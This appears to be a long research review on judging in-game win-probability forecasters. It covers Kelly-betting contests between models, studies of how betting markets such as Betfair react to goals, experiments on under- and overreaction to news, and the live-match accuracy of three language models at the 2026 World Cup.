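The Kelly formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Suppose we think Bob and Alice are equally likely to have the right model, and the home team wins immediately after their first bets. The probability that Bob's model is right would be 0.5 × 0.80/0.65, or 61.5%, which is also the share of the money Bob would hold. Beuoy therefore calls a forecaster's share its credibility. The comparison is less exact during a game, because the forecasters themselves set the market probability that determines the value of the bets.

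The method will probably favour correct forecasts over many games. A bettor with the correct probabilities can always leave its existing bets alone, so it changes them only when doing so raises its expected log wealth.

### How well it picks the better model

Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game similar to volleyball, in which the first team to 100 points wins if it leads by at least two. One model used the true chance that team A won each point, and the other was wrong in some way. The table shows how often, in 10,000 simulations, each method ranked the correct model first after a single game.

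| What the wrong model does | Kelly betting | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 53% per point when 50% is correct | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Gives A 50% per point when 53% is correct | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Reads too much into the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Follows an irrelevant variable | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

In the first two rows, one model always gives A a higher chance of winning than the other does. That model therefore has the better average score whenever A wins and the worse one whenever A loses, so the averages show only which team won. The more accurate model has the better average half of the time when the teams are equal, and about 80% of the time when A wins 53% of points, because A wins the game that often.

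Kelly betting was best at detecting models that changed their probabilities for no good reason. A model that overreacts to the last ten points bets on a team when its price is too high, then sells when the price falls back. It loses money on each swing, whoever wins the game. Such models also have positive excess movement, but Kelly betting shows how they compare with a particular rival as well.

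Beuoy then ran the contest over a series of games for 110 pairs of true and false point probabilities. After one game, Kelly betting was the most accurate method for 50 pairs, one of the average scores was the most accurate for 46, and 14 were tied. After five games, Kelly betting was best for 98 pairs. After 50 games, it was best for 61 and tied for 47, mostly because the average scores had become as accurate. The average scores also favour the correct model in the long run, but they take more games to do so.

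In each of these simulations, one of the two models was exactly right, which will rarely be true of real forecasters. A forecaster's share of the money can be read as the probability that it is right only if one of the two is right. If both are wrong, the money tends to go to the less wrong one, which might still be a poor forecaster.

### What a win does and doesn't show

Bob lost five of his nine points in the first quarter because he began at 80% and Alice began at 50%. Kelly betting combines errors in the starting forecast with errors in updating. A tester interested only in updating could compare forecasters in games where their starting forecasts were similar.

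Finishing ahead also doesn't prove that Alice's forecasts were right. Bob may have known that the home team was much stronger, lowered the forecast correctly after a bad first quarter, and waited for good evidence before raising it again, while Alice may have guessed. A forecaster gains in this contest when its rival later moves to the same probability, and two forecasters who agree on a wrong probability are not penalized. A faster data feed can also give a forecaster an advantage without better judgement. If one AI system learns of a goal 30 seconds before the other, it can bet at the old odds and win money.

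Kelly betting and average scores can favor different models. Beuoy compared ESPN's NFL model with the free Open Source Football model on a 2023 game between Philadelphia and Seattle. ESPN's model had the better average Brier score, 0.576 against 0.633, because it gave Seattle, the eventual winner, a higher chance for most of the game. But with 33 seconds left and Seattle behind by four points, ESPN's model gave Seattle an 18.8% chance and the Open Source Football model gave it 29.4%. Seattle scored a touchdown on the next play, and ESPN's model finished with only 40% of the money. One game isn't enough to tell which model is better, but this one shows how much more weight Kelly betting gives to a surprising play than average scores do.

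This can be a problem even over a long series. Beuoy also ran a contest over all 84 games of the 2023 NBA playoffs between a model from the website FiveThirtyEight and the one Beuoy publishes at Inpredictable. FiveThirtyEight's model finished with about 64% of the money, but late in the playoffs it was slightly behind, with 47%. Then Boston, trailing Miami by one point, took a rebound with a second left. FiveThirtyEight's model gave Boston a 19% chance of winning, and Inpredictable's gave it 5%. Boston scored, and FiveThirtyEight's share rose to 69%. The contest covered more than 31,000 plays, but Inpredictable's model might have won it without that basket.

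A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can lose all their money on one play and have none left to bet in later games. An AI system that rounds 99.7% up to 100% therefore risks losing everything to a single late comeback. A tester can limit the loss by setting a minimum and maximum probability in advance. If the tester also starts each game with equal money and averages the change in log wealth over many games, they can calculate a standard error and see whether one game decided the contest.

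## How betting markets react to goals and other scores

Most updates during a game follow minor events, so a test that uses all of them can hide a poor response to a goal. Economists use event studies to see how a market reacts to one important piece of news. They record the price just before the news, just after it and over the next few minutes, along with the final result. If the price keeps moving in the same direction after the first jump, traders probably underreacted at first, and if it reverses, they probably overreacted.

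*Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets* (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2022) gives an example from May 2014. Southampton scored first against Manchester United after about 27 minutes, and the probability of a Southampton win implied by Betfair's prices rose from 35% to 62%. United equalised early in the second half and the match ended 1–1. One match can't show whether 62% was too high, so event studies average over many goals.

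### Removing the effect of the clock

The correct price for the leading team rises with every minute that passes without another goal. A researcher who looked only at matches with no further goals would mistake this rise for a slow reaction to the first goal. In the earlier example, where the home team goes 1–0 up with 30 minutes left, its chance of winning rises from 73.3% to 82.3% if neither team scores in the next 15 minutes.

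In 39% of matches, there is another goal within those 15 minutes. The home team's average chance in those matches is 59%, which brings the average over all matches back to 73.3%, as it must for a martingale. So correct prices don't drift on average, as long as the researcher includes the matches with another goal.

In the first study of goals and in-play prices, *Testing the Efficiency of Markets in the 2002 World Cup* (2007), Gil and Levitt found that prices kept rising for 10 to 15 minutes after a goal and took this as evidence of inefficiency. Karen Croxson and James Reade objected that even efficient prices should drift after a goal. Gil and Levitt had already argued in a footnote that efficient prices should be flat on average, whatever process produces the goals, and added that several readers had been confused about this.

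Gil and Levitt kept the minutes that followed a second goal, so their average shouldn't drift merely because time passes. But they dropped every minute without a trade and gave more weight to minutes with heavy trading. If people trade more or less when a lead holds than when it disappears, the weighted average can drift even if the prices are right.

A researcher can avoid the problem by studying a period when the clock isn't running, or by comparing the price at a fixed time after the goal with the final result. The second method needs no model of normal drift, because a correct price already accounts for the time left.

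### Slow prices at the 2002 World Cup

Gil and Levitt studied trades on 50 World Cup matches on Intrade, an exchange where people bought and sold contracts on each result. A goal raised the scoring team's price by 20 to 30 points on average. The rise was about 30 points when the goal put the team one or two goals ahead and slightly less than 20 when it levelled the match. Buying the scoring team's contract one to three minutes after a goal and selling it 13 to 15 minutes after the goal would have made about 4%, or 2.4% after fees.

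That is weak evidence. The sample has about 116 goals. In the roughly 12 minutes between buying and selling, the teams score another 0.31 goals on average, and each one moves the price by about 25 points. The change in price therefore has a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, and the average over 116 goals has a standard error of 1.3 points. On a contract that costs 60, a 4% return is 2.4 points, which is less than two standard errors. Gil and Levitt's own tests rejected the hypothesis that prices were equal early and late in the period, but the evidence looks borderline.

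The market was also very thin. A given contract went untraded in about two-thirds of the minutes of play, and the typical gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was three or four points. A bettor who bought at the higher price and sold at the lower one would have lost the whole profit. Timing errors could also have made the market look slow, since two assistants matched the trades to the minutes of play by hand and sometimes disagreed by a minute or two.

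### Goals just before half-time

In *Information and Efficiency*, Reade and Croxson (2013) studied goals scored just before half-time because there is no play during the break, so a price that already reflects the goal should not move. They found that Betfair prices updated "swiftly and fully".

The design handles time decay well, and it can also reveal a slow adjustment from a modest number of matches, because little moves the price during the break except traders changing their minds. During play, another goal can swamp a small drift. The sample was 53 matches, according to a later study by Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page.

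However, a flat price can still be wrong, because the price won't move if everyone underreacts to a goal and nobody corrects the mistake before the second half. The match results could reveal such an error, but 53 matches are only enough to estimate the average to within about 12 points either way. The study also doesn't show how traders respond to a goal near the end of a match, since a goal in the 45th minute leaves half the match to play.

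### Checking the price against the result

*The Role of Surprise* (Choi and Hui, 2012) examines the first goal in each of 2,017 matches traded on Betfair between 2006 and 2011, a large enough sample to use the match results. It leaves out penalties because Betfair suspends trading when the referee awards the penalty rather than when the player scores. It defines a goal's surprise by taking each team's chance of winning one minute before the goal and subtracting the scoring team's chance from the other team's. If a team with a 20% chance scores against a team with a 55% chance, the surprise is 0.35.

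Their simplest comparison counts how many wins the prices implied two minutes after the goal, and how many the scoring teams achieved.

| Who scored first | Matches | Wins implied by prices | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team more likely to win | 1,299 | 1,014 (78.1%) | 1,067 (82.1%) |
| The team less likely to win | 638 | 314 (49.2%) | 320 (50.2%) |
| A big underdog (surprise above 0.4) | 145 | 42 (28.8%) | 38 (26.2%) |

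The big underdogs are part of the second group. Prices were four points too low when the likelier team scored, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A general tendency to underprice strong teams explains little of the gap. Gauriot and Page estimated that tendency from all Betfair trades in a larger sample, and their figures imply an error of only about 0.8 points at a price of 78%.

Choi and Hui then fitted a logistic regression, in which the correct log-odds two minutes after the goal equal:

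market log-odds + 0.157 − 0.385 × surprise

The correction is zero at a surprise of 0.41. The formula implies that traders underreact to smaller surprises and overreact to larger ones. Choi and Hui suggest that people rely too much on their existing beliefs, an error that psychologists call conservatism, but give surprising news extra weight because it attracts attention.

The evidence for overreaction is much weaker than for underreaction. It rests on the 145 matches in the last row of the table, where the prices implied fewer than four more wins than occurred, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The regression finds overreaction mainly by extending a straight line from the other matches. A second model, which tracks prices second by second, finds clear overreaction to the most surprising goals, but its precision is hard to believe because its margin of error for the average underreaction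 is about 20 times smaller than the regression's, from the same matches. It also relies on a Poisson model of how prices should drift, so any error in that model could look like traders correcting themselves.

Choi and Hui conclude that the market corrects its errors in around five minutes. In their second model, the error shrinks by about 40% a minute. But the scoring team's average price was 68.6% two minutes after the goal and 69.4% after six, while these teams won 71.2% of matches. By that measure, the market closed only about a third of the gap in those four minutes. The remaining 1.8 percentage points are just under two standard errors, so they might be due to chance, but the data don't show that the error had disappeared.

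### When the underdog scores

Angelini and colleagues studied the same exchange and found that traders underreact when an underdog scores, whereas Choi and Hui found signs that they overreact to a big underdog's goal. Angelini and colleagues had prices at ten-second intervals for 1,004 Premier League matches between 2009 and 2014, of which 882 had a goal. They regressed the result minus the price on the time of the first goal and the scoring team's chance before kickoff. Prices for the team that conceded showed no sign of bias. Prices for the team that scored were too low when an underdog scored, especially late in the match, and too high when a favourite scored early.

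Some of the mispricing after a goal arises because prices in this sample were already wrong before anyone scored. By the regression estimates, an away team priced at 10% before kickoff had a 13.5% chance of winning. Suppose the team scores and traders multiply its odds by exactly the right amount, raising its price to 45%. The correct figure would be 53.5%, because the starting price was too low. The error has grown from 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points, even though traders responded correctly to the goal. Angelini and colleagues report that the error for away underdogs grew by about 12 points when they scored first. They measure the growth in percentage points, so an increase of this kind counts as a reaction to the goal.

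Whelan's much larger sample of Betfair matches had no significant bias before kickoff, but Angelini and colleagues found that betting on underdogs before kickoff would have been profitable in the 2019–20 season as well as in their original matches. Choi and Hui's 638 goals by the less likely team are a better guide to what happens after a goal. The price after those goals was only one point too low, which could be due to chance.

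The first prices after a goal need care because betting may still be suspended. Angelini and colleagues measured some prices only 20 seconds after the goal, and describe Betfair's suspensions as typically lasting a few seconds. Choi and Hui put them at around two minutes. If any of the 20-second prices were left over from before the goal, the odds on the scoring team would look too generous, even though nobody could have bet at those odds.

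### Goals off the post

Teams score more when they are attacking, and traders may already be mispricing a match in which one side is on top before a goal is scored. Gauriot and Page (2026), in *How Market Prices React to Information*, address this by comparing shots that hit the post and go in with shots that hit the post and bounce out, because the difference between them is close to luck.

Gauriot and Page's 2020 working paper, published by New York University Abu Dhabi, covers 7,703 matches in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2006 and 2014. Players hit the post 5,176 times, and 970 of those shots went in. Gauriot and Page match each goal with shots from nearly the same place on the pitch that stayed out. They then compare what a bettor would have made by backing the shooting team after each kind of shot and holding the bet to the end of the match. Any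 bias in prices before the shot should affect both groups, so a difference in returns points to the reaction to the goal.

On average, there was no abnormal return after a goal. However, the paper found underreaction when the news was large and came towards the end of a match. The published version adds that the underreaction didn't last long.

Gauriot and Page call their average result quite precise, but final results are noisy. By a rough calculation, 970 goals are enough to measure an average error only to within two or three points either way. That rules out a large average error, but it may not rule out the error of about three points that Choi and Hui found two minutes after a goal. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

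### Prices that are too low for the leader

*The Efficiency of ‘In-Play’ Australian Rules Football Betting Markets* tests bookmakers' odds at the three breaks in each match of the 2009 season, when the clock stops as it does at half-time in football. The leading team won more often than the odds implied. This bias grew as the match went on and was larger when the leader was the away team and the favourite. Simple bets that exploited it made significant profits.

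One season has fewer than 200 matches, so this would be weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with what Gauriot and Page found after large, late goals, and with Whelan's finding that second-half bettors on Betfair pay too much for teams that are unlikely to win. Prices in Augenblick and Rabin's Betfair data also moved too little late in events. Traders seem to slightly overestimate the losing side's chances, whether or not its opponent's goal was a surprise.

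The table puts the six studies side by side.

| Study | Sample | When it measures prices | Main finding | Best profit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil and Levitt | Intrade, 50 matches | Each minute for 15 minutes | Underreaction | 2.4% after fees |
| Reade and Croxson | Betfair, 53 matches | Half-time break | Full, fast reaction | None |
| Choi and Hui | Betfair, 2,017 matches | From 2 minutes | Underreaction, except to very surprising goals | 2.8% after commission |
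| Angelini and colleagues | Betfair, 882 matches with a goal | 20 seconds to 5 minutes | Prices too low for underdogs that score late, too high for favourites that score early | 70% before commission |
| Gauriot and Page | Betfair, 970 goals off the post | From the first trade | Correct on average, brief underreaction to large news | None on average |
| Australian Rules study | Bookmakers, one season | Breaks between quarters | Prices too low for the leader | "Significant" |

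### Could anyone have made money?

A mispricing that survives fees and delays is stronger evidence against an efficient market than one calculated without them. The 70% return in the table comes from 64 bets on away teams, placed 20 seconds after they scored. The 26 bets placed five minutes after the goal returned 25%, little more than one standard error above zero. Angelini and colleagues also used the results of these matches to decide which bets to include. They report similar results for the last 100 matches, which they kept out of the estimates, but that sample is too small to settle much.

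Choi and Hui's profit is more believable because it comes from 1,937 bets. Their strategy was to back the scoring team, or bet against it if the goal was very surprising. Bets placed two minutes after the goal made 2.8% after commission, compared with 1.9% at three minutes and 0.8% at six. Only the two-minute profit is clearly different from zero. People traded about £43,000 per match in the minute after the two-minute bets, so money was available. The gap between back and lay odds needn't have wiped out the profit either, because at odds of about 1.43, one step of 0.01 is worth 0.7% of the price. But Choi and Hui set the cut-off for a surprising goal after seeing the same data, so a real bettor would probably have made less.

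Defenders of efficient markets can reasonably argue that the large profits come from small samples and that the best-designed studies find prices close to correct. Gauriot and Page suggest that a goal is easy for traders to price because everyone notices it and knows which team it helps. If so, traders may price a tactical change or a minor injury less accurately, but none of the six studies tests this.

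Conservatism predicts the underreaction that Choi and Hui found, as does laboratory evidence that people respond too little to strong signals. But prices can underreact even when no individual trader does. Gauriot and Page point to a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen in which traders have limited budgets. As a team's price rises, its most confident backers can afford fewer contracts, so the price has to stay low enough to attract less confident buyers.

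Old offers can slow a market's response to a goal too. On Intrade, traders who offered both to buy and to sell took about 30% of their losses in the minute before a goal and the minute of the goal, presumably because other people accepted their offers before they could cancel them. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) found that contracts with more liquidity on TradeSports, Intrade's sister site, were priced no more accurately, and sometimes less accurately. Tetlock's explanation is that people who post offers don't allow for what others may know, and their offers slow the price's response to news. Choi and Hui also found no link between trading volume and the size of the error on Betfair. So a busy market isn't necessarily more accurate in the minutes after a goal, although its prices are easier to measure.

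### How wrong the benchmark can be

A tester who compares an AI forecaster with a busy football market can expect the scoring team's market price to be about three points too low two minutes after the first goal, or about four points too low if the favourite scored. Six minutes after the goal, the average error is probably two points or less.

The effect on the response slope depends on how much the goal should have moved the price. In the example of two equal teams with 30 minutes left, Choi and Hui's formula implies that the market would reach only about 70% after two minutes, instead of the correct 73.3%. A forecaster who responded perfectly would then have a slope of 1.08.

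The distortion is larger when a strong favourite scores, because the correct change is smaller. In the 484 matches in Choi and Hui where the scoring team was favoured by more than 40 percentage points before the goal, prices implied an 86.1% chance that it would win, and it won 88.4% of the time. If such a team began at 70%, a perfect forecaster would have a slope of 1.21 and would appear to be clearly overreacting.

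The market's known errors are mostly underreactions, so a forecaster that moves less than the market after a goal has probably underreacted by more than the slope suggests. A forecaster that moves 10% or 20% more than the market may be right. In other sports, a forecaster may be right to move further beyond the market than that, since Kalshi's basketball prices appeared to fall much further short of a full reaction.

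The tester can reduce the problem by also comparing the forecast with the price six minutes after the goal, when traders have had time to correct themselves. The comparison must include matches in which another goal was scored in those six minutes, or the leader's price will drift upwards for the reason given earlier. Those extra goals add noise, but much less than using the final result would. With 400 goals, the standard error is about half a point using the later price and more than two points using the results.

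## Overreaction to weak news and underreaction to strong news

Football markets mostly underreact to goals, but the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data, who forecast geopolitical events, moved their probabilities about 20% too much. Augenblick and colleagues (2025) argue that people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, because they can usually tell whether news should raise or lower a probability, but not by how much. This could explain both results, since a goal is strong news and most of what people read about a distant election is weak.

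### Shrinking towards the middle

A fan who sees a basket knows that it helps the team that scored, but can only estimate how much, which depends on the clock and the score. When estimates are rough, a piece of news that looks unusually strong has probably been overestimated a little, so it makes sense to shift the estimate towards the strength of typical news. In the extreme case, someone who can tell good news from bad but can't judge its strength changes the log-odds by the same amount every time, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news.

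To turn this into a formula, Augenblick and colleagues assume that true strengths, and people's errors in estimating them, both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On average, people then react as if:

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

Strength here is the size of the change in log-odds that the news warrants. The exponent β is the variance of the true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. It equals 1 for someone who makes no errors and falls towards 0 as the errors grow. The value of k depends partly on how strong people expect news to be before they see it.

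The paper's first experiment gave a k of 0.88 and a β of 0.76. The table applies those values to a forecaster who starts at 50%.

| True strength | Correct new probability | Perceived strength | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.15 | 53.8% |
| 0.58 | 64% | 0.58 | 64% |
| 3.00 | 95.3% | 2.03 | 88.4% |

The forecaster reacts about 50% too much to the weak news and about a third too little to the strong news. In the earlier football example, a goal with 30 minutes left has a strength of 2.02 and should raise the home team's chance from 26.7% to 73.3%, but this forecaster would raise it only to 62%.

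The rule also implies that the reaction depends on how the news is divided. Ten pieces of news with a strength of 0.1 each would move this forecaster by a total of 1.53, but one piece with a strength of 1 would move it by only 0.88. The same forecaster could therefore seem to overreact if a tester asked every minute and to underreact if the tester asked every ten minutes. Augenblick and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote to a 2023 draft. But it isn't clear that people add up small reactions this way, because participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card that was as strong as all of them together.

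As its authors acknowledge, the theory doesn't predict overreaction if people ignore weak news altogether or can't tell which side it helps, which might happen when a team changes its tactics.

### Guessing the deck

In the card experiments, a computer picked one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed each participant a single card from it. Participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. In the first experiment, with 500 people, the correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they really were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they really were.

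Psychologists had run many experiments like this and had nearly always found underreaction. But none of the 21 such papers in a 2019 review had tested an individual signal, such as one card, that should have moved a 50% forecast to less than 60%, which is the range where the overreaction occurred.

A second experiment, with another 500 people, varied the starting probability between 25% and 50% and found the same pattern, with a β of 0.61. Participants neglected base rates only slightly, giving their starting log-odds about 98% of the correct weight.

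People who guessed a number on the correct side of 50% would also seem to overreact to weak cards and underreact to strong ones. Guessing can't fully explain the pattern, because average answers rose steadily with the strength of the card, and 96% of answers were exactly 50% when the card carried no information. But some of the evidence for the theory's mechanism is weaker than it looks. Augenblick and colleagues found a stronger pattern among participants who weighted the cards less consistently, and they take inconsistency as a sign of imprecise estimates. However, anyone who follows the rule gives weak and strong cards different weights, and so will look inconsistent by this measure. The pattern was also weaker in later rounds and among people who did better on a short reasoning test. This is better evidence for the mechanism, although less guessing could also explain it.

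### Five hundred basketball fans

The third experiment used basketball, which participants already understood, because calculating the odds on a deck of cards is a bit like a maths exam. In April 2024, 500 American basketball fans forecast the winners of made-up NBA games between two unnamed teams. Each fan saw four sequences of play, one from each quarter, in random order.

1. Each sequence began with 2:40 left in the quarter and one team ahead by one or five points. The fan was told that team's chance of winning.
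2. The team with the ball either scored two points or missed and lost the ball. The two were equally likely.
3. The fan gave a new probability, with the earlier events and answers still on the screen.
4. This happened for four possessions in a row, with 10 to 15 seconds passing each time.

The fans gave 8,000 forecasts in all. The benchmark was Inpredictable's online calculator, which estimates win probability from the score difference, the time left and which team has the ball. Ten randomly chosen fans could win $50, and the closer their answers were to the calculator's, the higher their chance of winning.

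Augenblick and colleagues measured each reaction as a response slope against the calculator, starting from the fan's own previous answer.

The time remaining accounted for nearly all the variation in how much a basket should change a team's chance of winning. NBA teams average about one point per possession, so a two-point basket leaves a team only about one point better off than expected. By Stern's formula with a σ of 14, one extra point in an even game raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 53% late in the first quarter and to about 62% late in the fourth.

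Fans understood that late baskets matter more, but underestimated how much more. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight and events in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of the correct weight, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter. With those weights, the first-quarter basket would raise a fan's estimate to 55% instead of 53%, and the fourth-quarter basket would raise it to 58% at most instead of 62%.

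The result depends on the calculator. If it understates the effect of a basket, a sensible fan will seem to overreact. Random errors in the calculator's change could also create some of this pattern, because Augenblick and colleagues divide by that change. Calculator errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because it also appears in average reactions for each quarter, where random errors largely cancel, and a calculator that the researchers built themselves gave very similar estimates.

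The fans' k was 0.40 and their β was 0.41, so they were much less sensitive to strength than the card players. They also switched to underreaction at much weaker news, the kind that should move a 50% forecast to about 55%, compared with 64% for the card players. For news that should move 50% to 60%, the card estimates imply a reaction 9% too large and the basketball estimates imply one 32% too small. Both groups overreacted to weak news and underreacted to strong news, but they switched at different strengths, so a tester can't assume that another forecaster will switch at either point.

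### Five sports on Betfair

Nobody knows the correct strength of each piece of news in a real betting market. Augenblick and colleagues use time as a substitute for strength, because news usually matters more as the result gets closer. They simulated a million games like the one between Red and Blue, with 27 periods instead of three. A forecaster who always overreacted had too much movement in every period, and one who always underreacted had too little. A forecaster who followed the signal-strength rule had too much movement early in the game and too little late.

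Price changes have to be sorted by something known in advance, such as the time since the game began. Sorting them by how much uncertainty each one removed would produce false results even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose Red leads after the first period of the three-period game, so its chance is 75%. If it goes to 100%, movement is 0.0625 and uncertainty falls by 0.1875. If it goes to 50%, movement is again 0.0625, but uncertainty rises by 0.0625. A regression of movement on uncertainty reduction across these individual changes would therefore have a slope of zero, because the two quantities match only on average.

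The paper uses more than 5 million Betfair prices from 2006 to 2014. It divides the average game length in each sport into 24 equal windows (5.5 minutes each in basketball) and regresses average movement in each window on average uncertainty reduction. If the market were Bayesian, the regression would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Sport | Events | Constant | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
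| Football | 175,026 | 0.0009 | 0.918 (0.005) |
| Basketball | 48,430 | 0.0018 | 0.806 (0.008) |
| Baseball | 16,536 | 0.0026 | 0.889 (0.013) |
| Ice hockey | 19,445 | 0.0018 | 0.945 (0.013) |
| American football | 3,212 | 0.0015 | 0.912 (0.027) |

Every constant is above 0 and every slope is below 1, as the theory predicts. A constant of 0.0018 equals the movement produced when a price rises three points and then falls back, with no gain in certainty. In basketball, movement dropped below uncertainty reduction around the end of the third quarter, close to the point where the fans switched. Ice hockey fits less well, because movement rose above uncertainty reduction again in the final period.

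The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the slopes, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. In the 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues report a football slope of 0.839 with 12 windows and 0.847 with 36. Both differ from 0.918 by more than ten standard errors, so the choice of windows affects the slope far more than chance does. With 12 windows, the ice hockey slope was 0.987, which isn't significantly different from 1.

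### How two errors can average out to zero

The football figures show how a market can pass a test of total movement while making two opposite errors. In a window where uncertainty should fall by 0.002, the regression line gives movement of 0.0027, which is 37% too much. Where uncertainty should fall by 0.04, it gives 0.0376, which is 6% too little. A match that starts at 50% has 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, so the line implies the following movement over all 24 windows:

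24 × 0.0009 + 0.918 × 0.25 = 0.251

That is almost exactly the 0.25 expected of a Bayesian, and it fits the score of 1.01 that Augenblick and Rabin found for whole football matches.

An average response slope can hide the same errors. The forecaster in the first table has a slope of 1.53 for the weak news and 0.68 for the strong news. In a sample with three such weak pieces of news for every five strong ones, its average slope would be 1.00.

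### Noise, late comebacks and other explanations

Random variation in prices adds movement without reducing uncertainty, so it could produce a positive constant even if nobody overreacted. The football data contain about 26 prices per match, or roughly one per window, and random variation with a standard deviation of about two percentage points in each price would account for the whole constant. That would be large for a busy match, where the back and lay prices may be only half a point apart. But the data include up to one price a minute, so with only 26 prices per match, many of these matches probably had long gaps between trades. This makes noise a serious rival explanation for the early overreaction.

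It can't explain the late underreaction, because noise never makes movement smaller on average. If anything, it hides some of the shortfall.

The late shortfall could instead come from what bettors are willing to pay. Whelan found that Betfair users overpay for unlikely comebacks late in matches. Suppose a favourite is priced at 97% and wins 99% of the time. The average excess movement from that price to the result is then (2 × 0.97 − 1) × (0.97 − 0.99), or −0.019. The market would seem to underreact to strong news even if everyone had judged the news correctly and some people enjoyed betting on a comeback.

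Augenblick and colleagues recognise that prices may differ from beliefs, but argue that this matters less when they compare early and late prices in the same market, provided that the relationship between prices and beliefs stays the same during the event. Whelan's results suggest that the relationship may change, because the overpricing was much worse in the second half. Angelini and colleagues describe models in which longshots are overpriced or underpriced depending on how much bettors dislike risk, so the relationship could also change if bettors who are more willing to take risks arrive late in a match.

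The basketball fans are the best evidence against this objection, because they underreacted in the fourth quarter even though they weren't trading. The Betfair data alone would be much less convincing.

Kalshi's NBA prices moved only 0.64 times as much as a model's in the same minute. This may not contradict the theory of overreaction to weak news, even though most minutes of basketball contain only weak news, because the regression behind the figure gives the most weight to large changes, which tend to come late in close games. Timing errors may also have lowered the figure.

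Other experiments suggest that how people react to news depends on more than signal strength. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* reports that people underreacted to signals when judging a hidden state, but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting an outcome. Guessing which deck a card came from is the first kind of task, and predicting who will win a match is closer to the second. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect one feature of a problem overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but that neglecting several features can make them overreact to both. A match has several such features, including the clock, the score and the strength of the teams.

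### Surprising goals and decisive goals

Surprising news is not necessarily strong news, so Choi and Hui's finding that bettors overreact to very surprising goals need not conflict with a theory in which people underreact to strong news. An outsider's early goal is unlikely but leaves the favourite plenty of time to recover. A late goal between evenly matched teams is as likely to come from one side as the other, but it usually decides the match.

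For the first goal of a match, the two measures are related in a simple way. Let a be the scoring team's chance of winning just before the goal, and b the other team's. After the goal, the scoring team wins unless the other team outscores it in the rest of the match. If the goal doesn't change how often the teams score, the chance of that is still b. The scoring team's chance of winning therefore goes from a to 1 − b, and:

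- **Surprise** = b − a
- **Strength** = ln((1 − a)/a) + ln((1 − b)/b)

Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the surprise but leaves the strength unchanged. So at any given moment in a goalless match, the first goal is equally strong news whichever team scores it. The table gives three examples from the Poisson model. In the first two, the favourite can expect to score 2 more goals and the outsider 0.6. In the third, each team can expect to score 0.1.

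| First goal | Chance before | Chance after | Surprise | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider scores early | 10% | 29% | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Favourite scores early | 71% | 90% | −0.60 | 1.3 |
| One of two equal teams scores late | 9% | 91% | 0 | 4.7 |

All three goals are well above the strength at which the card players or the basketball fans began to underreact. If football bettors are similar, they should underreact to all three, and most of all to the late goal. Choi and Hui did find underreaction on average, and Gauriot and Page found it after large news late in matches. Angelini and colleagues also found that the later a home team scored the first goal, the more its price fell short, and this was still statistically significant five minutes after the goal. The time of the goal made no clear difference for away teams.

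Timing may explain a small part of the effect that Choi and Hui attribute to surprise. A first goal can't be very surprising by their measure near the end of a match, because by then neither team in a goalless match has much chance of winning. So the very surprising first goals don't include the latest and most decisive ones, for which the signal-strength theory predicts the worst underreaction. But first goals by strong favourites don't include those late goals either, so timing can't explain why bettors would react differently to the two kinds of goal.

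The evidence that surprise affects under- or overreaction is suggestive at best. In Choi and Hui's data, prices two minutes after the goal were too low by about 0.26 in log-odds when the more likely team had scored and by about 0.04 when the less likely team had. The difference, about two standard errors, suggests that surprise reduces underreaction, but the evidence that it leads to overreaction is weaker still.

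## How language models update during live matches

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *WorldCupArena*, which asked three models for new forecasts during matches at the 2026 World Cup. Their forecasts became more accurate after goals, as almost any forecaster's would have. The published results don't show whether the models changed their probabilities by the right amount.

### Three models at the World Cup

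The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Ding and colleagues used newer versions of two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at the same tournament. The developers have since replaced all three of the original models.

Each prompt gave the current minute, the score, the events so far and any available match statistics. The model then updated its probabilities for the three results and its predicted final score. The researchers collected 2,957 valid forecasts from 100 matches, or about ten per model in each match. The median gap between forecasts was 6.8 minutes, but the timing was uneven, and several knockout matches had much longer gaps.

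The researchers averaged each model's forecasts within a match before averaging across matches, so every match counts equally. The table shows how often each model gave the highest probability to the actual result. The first column comes from the main part of the study, in which the same models made forecasts 24 hours before kickoff.

| Model | Day before | 0–30 min | 31–60 min | 61–90 min | 91+ min |
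|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.4% | 66.1% | 64.4% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.7% | 52.9% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.8% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 75.8% | 73.8% |

The last column covers only eight or nine matches per model, so a single match can change it by more than ten points. The other columns have standard errors of about five points, large enough to explain the small mid-match dips for Claude and Gemini.

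GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy at the start of matches is harder to dismiss. More information should never make a Bayesian's first choice less accurate on average, but GPT-5.4 was 13 points less accurate in the first half-hour than the day before. This drop is almost two standard errors if the two sets of forecasts were unrelated, and more if they usually agreed.

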